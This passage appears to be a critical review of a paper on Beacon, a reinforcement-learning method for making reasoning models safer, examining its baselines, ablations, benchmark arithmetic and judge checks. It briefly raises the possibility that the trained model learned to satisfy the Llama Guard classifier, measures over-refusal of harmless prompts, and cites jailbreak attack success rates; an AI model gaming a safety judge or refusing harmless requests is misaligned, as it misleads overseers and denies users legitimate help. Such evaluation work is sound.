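| Beacon | 1.9% | 1.2% | 80.6% |

None of the three modified versions of GRPO improves on the original. The researchers conclude that generic fixes for advantage collapse are not enough for safety. A fix proposed by He and colleagues, which this comparison leaves out, illustrates why this is likely. It adds invented rewards to a uniform group's statistics, so the real responses' rewards no longer equal the mean. If all eight responses failed, all eight get the same negative advantage. In mathematics, this raised accuracy by 4 to 6 points. In safety, it would make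 the eight unsafe responses less likely without indicating what the model should write instead, so the probability could move to other unsafe responses.

But if all these runs used the same heavy KL penalty and entropy bonus, those terms could have limited improvement in every run. The similar scores would then be weak evidence about advantage collapse.

The result for SFT followed by GRPO is the hardest to interpret because the researchers don't say what data they used for the supervised stage. Its safety error is almost three times that of ThinkSafe, which is SFT alone. If the supervised stage used ThinkSafe's data, GRPO must have undone much of the benefit, perhaps because the KL penalty pulled the policy back towards the original model. If it used other data, the comparison doesn't test whether GRPO adds anything to ThinkSafe. This omission is serious because the obvious alternative to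 mixing ThinkSafe's traces with GRPO is to apply them in sequence, as TARS does with its own traces.

There is also little information about how the DPO run chose its pairs. Its safety error is only 1.7 points below the untrained model's, whereas SaLT-DPO and IPO made similar models much safer. The table therefore shows only that Beacon beat these particular runs, not how DPO, GRPO and SFT rank in general.

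### What the ablations attribute to each part

The table compares several partial versions of Beacon trained on Qwen3-8B. The last column shows how often the policy's rollouts on harmful prompts were safe. The first row repeats the plain GRPO result from the main comparison.

| Training | Safety error | XSTest refusals | Reasoning average | Safe rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain GRPO | 15.52% | 2.0% | 78.1% | – |
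| Filter only | 5.16% | 10.2% | 78.3% | 24.3% |
| Filter and references | 2.36% | 14.4% | 78.9% | 49.7% |
| Everything except the filter | 5.42% | 1.4% | 79.2% | 50.5% |
| Everything except the references | 4.68% | 1.6% | 79.5% | 50.4% |
| Everything except the split reward | 2.04% | 7.8% | 80.0% | 50.3% |
| Everything except the harmless-prompt KL penalty | 2.25% | 6.6% | 79.9% | 50.3% |
| Full Beacon | 1.88% | 1.2% | 80.6% | 50.6% |

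The safety error column seems to mix two measures or to contain an error. The version with the filter and references has a safety error of 2.36% but refuses 14.4% of the XSTest prompts. If XSTest made up a quarter of the average, those refusals alone would contribute 3.6 points, so that row must use a different average, presumably one without XSTest. But the full model's 1.88% does include XSTest, since its average over the three harmful-prompt benchmarks is 2.10%. If the other rows leave XSTest out, the version without the split reward is slightly safer on harmful prompts than the full model, at 2.04% against 2.10%.

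The over-refusal results are easier to accept, since it makes sense that a reward for usefulness and a penalty for drifting from the original behaviour would each reduce refusals of harmless prompts. Those refusals rise to 7.8% without the split reward, 6.6% without the extra KL penalty, and 14.4% without either.

Beacon's filter has a surprisingly large effect. By itself, it lowers the safety error from 15.5% to 5.2%, about three quarters of Beacon's improvement over GRPO. Removing it from the full method raises the error to 5.4%, slightly worse than ThinkSafe's 4.5%. The filter only drops the two middle rollouts in each group of eight, and it can't help with the uniformly unsafe groups that motivate the method. Dropping rollouts this way gives the rarer outcome more weight, which may help a little when safe responses are scarce, but a threefold reduction from such a small change needs replication.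 In *Not All Rollouts are Useful*, a stronger version of the idea mainly saved time.

The references, by contrast, seem less essential than the theory implies. The paper argues that the references compensate for the missing signal, because adding them to the filter doubled the share of safe rollouts from 24% to 50%. But the version with the split reward and extra KL penalty also reached 50% without references. Its safety error was 4.7%, about the same as ThinkSafe's, with similarly low over-refusal and a reasoning average one point higher. If that run is reliable, GRPO with a good reward can match ThinkSafe on Qwen3-8B without any supervised safety traces, and adding the references improves safety by almost 3 more points.

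This would be an important result for reinforcement learning, but it doesn't fit well with the plain GRPO baseline. The study doesn't include a run with only the split reward and the extra KL penalty, which would show whether the filter matters, or a run with only the references, which would show how much GRPO matters.

### Checks on the evidence

Beacon reuses published results for its supervised baselines. Its scores for ThinkSafe, STAR-1, SafeChain, the other supervised methods and the untrained models match those in the tables of Lee and colleagues almost digit for digit. This reuse is reasonable because both papers describe the same test procedure, but the matching scores don't independently confirm that ThinkSafe works or that STAR-1 does badly. Any weakness in the original baselines, such as the small number of updates for STAR-1, carries over to Beacon's comparisons.

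Beacon's AIME 2024 scores are also hard to reconcile with that procedure. The benchmark has 30 problems, and the researchers sample eight answers to each, so every score should be a multiple of 1/240. Nearly all the baselines' scores are, but none of Beacon's four is. Its 74.75% on Qwen3-8B, for example, falls between 179 correct answers (74.58%) and 180 (75.00%). Averaging over several training runs could produce such figures, but the researchers mention no repeated runs, and if Beacon alone had them, the comparison would be uneven. The discrepancy has little effect on the averages, but it makes small differences in reasoning scores less trustworthy.

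The safety results have better support. Llama Guard judged the harmful-prompt benchmarks and had also filtered ThinkSafe's references, so Beacon could in principle have learned to satisfy that classifier. When the researchers had GPT-6 judge the Qwen3-8B responses instead, the safety error was 2.1% for Beacon, 5.3% for ThinkSafe and 16.5% for GRPO. Human annotators gave 1.9%, 4.9% and 16.8%, though the researchers do not report how many responses the annotators read. Lee and colleagues also found that filtering ThinkSafe's data with WildGuard instead of Llama Guard changed its average on Qwen3-8B only from 4.5% to 5.1%.

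Four automated attacks (GCG, PAIR, AutoDAN and TAP), tested on 300 HarmBench requests, succeeded against Beacon 1.3% of the time on average, compared with 6.6% against ThinkSafe and 11.8% against GRPO. None of these attacks targets the supervised references specifically.

The paper doesn't link to any code, and no independent rerun or published critique seems to have appeared by early December 2026. Beacon needs ThinkSafe's data, eight rollouts per prompt and a reward model to score them, but the paper reports only the hardware (four A100 graphics cards for models of up to 8 billion parameters) and not the training time. On Qwen3-14B, ThinkSafe alone already reduces the safety error from 17.4% to 3.0%, so a developer with a strong starting model might gain little from Beacon's extra stage.

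Self-distillation is the most relevant competing method that the study does not test, although the study cites work on it by Fu and colleagues. The method addresses the same problem without a reward model or stored references. The study's reward, prompts and models would suit a comparison, provided that the GRPO baseline used a small KL penalty and no entropy bonus.
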